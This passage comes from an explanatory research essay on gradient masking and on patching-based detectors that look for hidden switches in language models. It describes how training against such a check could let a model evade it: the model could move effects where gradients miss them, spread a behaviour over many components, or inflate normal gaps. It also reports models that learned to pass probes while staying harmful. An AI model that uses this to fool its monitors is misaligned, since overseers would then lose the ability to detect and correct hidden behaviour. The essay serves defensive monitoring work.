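Catastrophic overfitting is one cause of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless for finding an attack even though a successful attack exists. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, others added randomness, and others used chains of computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

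They list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks that may change the image without limit still sometimes fail.
- Random search finds successful attacks where gradient-based search does not.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful.

The patching counterpart of random search is to choose components at random, patch them exactly, and see whether many with large effects have estimates near zero. The counterpart of unlimited attacks is to replace the whole residual stream at a late layer. This should change the answer, so an estimate of almost no effect would be suspicious. Neither sign proves intent, since saturated attention produces the same pattern in ordinary models. Their absence isn't reassuring either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist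 Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the five signs don't cover every case of masking.

Language models can also be given misleading gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows that a text classifier can be altered in this way while making nearly the same predictions as before.

### Training the gap down

Researchers can also train a network to have a small gap. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far an image classifier's loss departs from its linear estimate at the worst point within the allowed range:

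γ = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ · δ|.

The expression inside the bars is the patching gap, with an image x in place of the activation and the loss in place of the metric. But γ uses the worst change within a small range, whereas a patch makes one particular change, which may be large.

On CIFAR-10, models adversarially trained with one or two steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack. Models trained with four or more steps had a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% accuracy. Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training loss as a penalty. Using only two steps to search for the worst point, they reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, their full method reached 47.0% in 7 hours, compared with 39.7% in 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training.

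Those ImageNet figures are for pixel changes of up to 4. When Qin and colleagues trained for linearity over changes of up to 16, accuracy on normal images was only 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training, and both methods resisted only about 6% of attacks. A classifier has to respond differently to different images, so it can't be linear over too wide a range. Patches in language models are often large, and useful heads such as GPT-2's L4H11 have large gaps, so forcing every gap to zero would probably damage the model's ordinary skills.

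Penalties of this kind also don't reliably prevent a collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested more than twenty fast training methods under the same conditions. ELLE, which rewards local linearity, averaged 32.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong set of attacks, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those figures. The average under a 50-step attack was 47.19%, so even a 50-step test greatly overstated the classifiers' robustness. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty on misaligned gradients, was far more consistent and scored 47.99%. But it took 2.8 times as long as plain one-step training, compared with 3.5 times for multi-step training.

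### Two pressures in opposite directions

The definition of the gap can be rearranged:

exact effect = linear estimate + gap.

The gap is the difference between the effect and its estimate, so the size of the effect can't exceed the size of the estimate plus the size of the gap. This limits what training against a check can achieve. If patching a component changes the metric by 4, for example, the sizes of the estimate and the gap must add up to at least 4. Qin and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the change in an image classifier's loss.

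| What training penalises | Linear estimate | Gap | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Large estimates | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Large gaps | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both, down to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If developers penalise only large estimates, the model can keep the component's effect by moving it to where the gradient misses it, which widens the gap. This happened to the collapsed classifiers. If developers penalise only large gaps, the model can keep the effect by making it linear, which makes the gradient more accurate. A gap detector would then miss the component, but a detector that used the estimates could find it. With both penalties at full strength, the component can no longer have the effect.

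In practice, the penalties on the estimate and the gap would both need thresholds, because useful components have effects too. If each threshold is 2, a component with an effect of 4 can still pass if its estimate is 2 and its gap is 2. Checking both limits the effect to the sum of the two thresholds.

The reliability score can't replace an exact measurement here. Pushing the estimate towards zero raises the score if there is curvature at the starting point, but the score can still miss a switch further along. Zhang and Wang advise checking bounds on the absolute error when the estimate is close to zero. But those bounds require a known limit on how fast the curvature changes along the whole path, and an auditor looking for an unknown switch doesn't have that limit.

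### Why this would not trap every model

The argument about the two pressures applies to one component and one patch, but a behaviour can depend on many components. Suppose 100 components each add 0.05 to the metric linearly. Together they change it by 5, but each has an estimate of 0.05 and no gap, so each is unlikely to stand out. Patching groups would reveal more, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 components out of 100. Patching a whole layer covers every group within it, although large components have larger ordinary gaps.

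Training may also widen the range of gaps that counts as normal. Component A in the earlier example had a gap 5 spreads above its usual value. If further training makes the component's ordinary work more variable and raises the spread from 0.05 to 0.25, the same gap is only 1 spread above it. In the image experiments, the typical γ differed about a hundredfold between training methods, so there is room for such a change. A detector that relearned its usual gaps after each update would treat the new spread as normal. Its owner could check for this by comparing the spreads with those of the previous version, although a harmless update might increase them too.

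Finally, the patches in the check may never affect the behaviour. A penalty on gaps applies directly only to the changes that developers test. Similarly, training a classifier on one-step attacks can leave it vulnerable to multi-step ones. The switch in the earlier one-number example has no gap for small patches, so a penalty based on small patches would leave it unchanged. The metric can also miss the behaviour, as when it measures a model's choice between two names but the behaviour is writing flawed code.

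### Unannounced exact checks

An exact patch doesn't use the gradient, so masking the gradient can't hide a component from it. The remaining difficulty is compute, which random sampling reduces. If one of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B has an unusually large effect, patching 50 random heads on one prompt has a 4.3% chance of including it. Repeating this with a new sample on each of 50 prompts raises the chance to 89%, and at the speed Zhang and colleagues report, all 2,500 patches would take about 22 seconds. This calculation assumes that the head's effect appears on every prompt. If the effect appears only with a trigger that none of the prompts contain, more sampling won't reveal it.

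The sample of patches has to be unpredictable. If developers always patch the same heads in the same way, training can adapt the model to those patches and leave the rest of it unchanged.

Occasional exact checks have worked for image classifiers. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a single batch of training images after each pass through the data and stopped training when accuracy under attack suddenly fell. This raised their worst classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 38.86%, although its accuracy on normal images dropped from 85.18% to 71.14% because training ended early.

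A check that is too weak gives false reassurance. After the collapse that Pan studied, the classifier's robust accuracy was 86% under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack defeated the classifier. In another of Pan's runs, the classifier kept a high score under the ten-step attack on validation images but lost its robustness on the test set. Exact patching avoids errors from taking too few steps, but whoever runs the check can still choose the wrong component, replacement or metric.

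The timing of a remedy also matters. Pan's remedy returns the weights to their running average when accuracy under the ten-step attack falls too far below its best value. With a threshold of 8 percentage points, one run recovered and finished with 50.61% robust accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. Developers who found a suspicious change in a language model's gaps would similarly want to return to a version from before the change. They would need to have stored old versions, and they would lose whatever the model had learned since.

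### Varied interventions

Developers could also vary the replacement activations, patch sizes, groups of components and metrics, so that a model would have to pass many checks at once. Each variation needs its own record of usual gaps, so ten kinds of patch need about ten times as much compute on the trusted set. More variations also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

Adding variety to a check does not make up for inaccuracy. Wong and colleagues suggested that a random starting point prevents catastrophic overfitting by exposing the classifier to more diverse attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting a ten-step attack to changes of exactly +8 or −8 in every pixel, which removed most of the diversity. Training with the restricted attack gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% without the restriction. They also found that one-step training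 with a step of 7 did almost as well without a random start (45.35%) as with one (45.60%). The random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. For patching, this suggests that a thousand similar small patches would add less than a few exact ones that move activations far enough to reach a switch.

### Keeping the detector out of training

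*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that models trained against an internal monitor have learned to pass it. The simplest precaution is never to train on the detector's output.

Developers who keep the detector out of training give up a possible benefit, because training on a model's internals can improve its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which probes for harmful or dishonest text supply the training signal. When the probes stayed fixed, the models satisfied them completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers refitted the probes after every update, the models became much less harmful, although many of the answers that were no longer harmful were garbled text. One model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes could still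 detect harmful text after this training, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

Refitting is harder for a gap detector than for those probes, which were trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text and so had a known target at each refit. A detector for unknown behaviour has only its trusted set, and refitting it to the usual gaps after every update could make it accept the changes it was meant to find.

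A detector can influence which model developers keep even if it is never part of the training loss. Suppose it misses 10% of models with a hidden behaviour, and developers who get an alarm retrain and test again. If the behaviour returns each time and the misses are independent, the chance that a model with the behaviour passes within ten attempts is 65%. To avoid this, developers would have to investigate the cause of an alarm before retraining, or keep a second check that they don't use to choose the model. Both take time, and the second check loses its value once developers start choosing models by its results.
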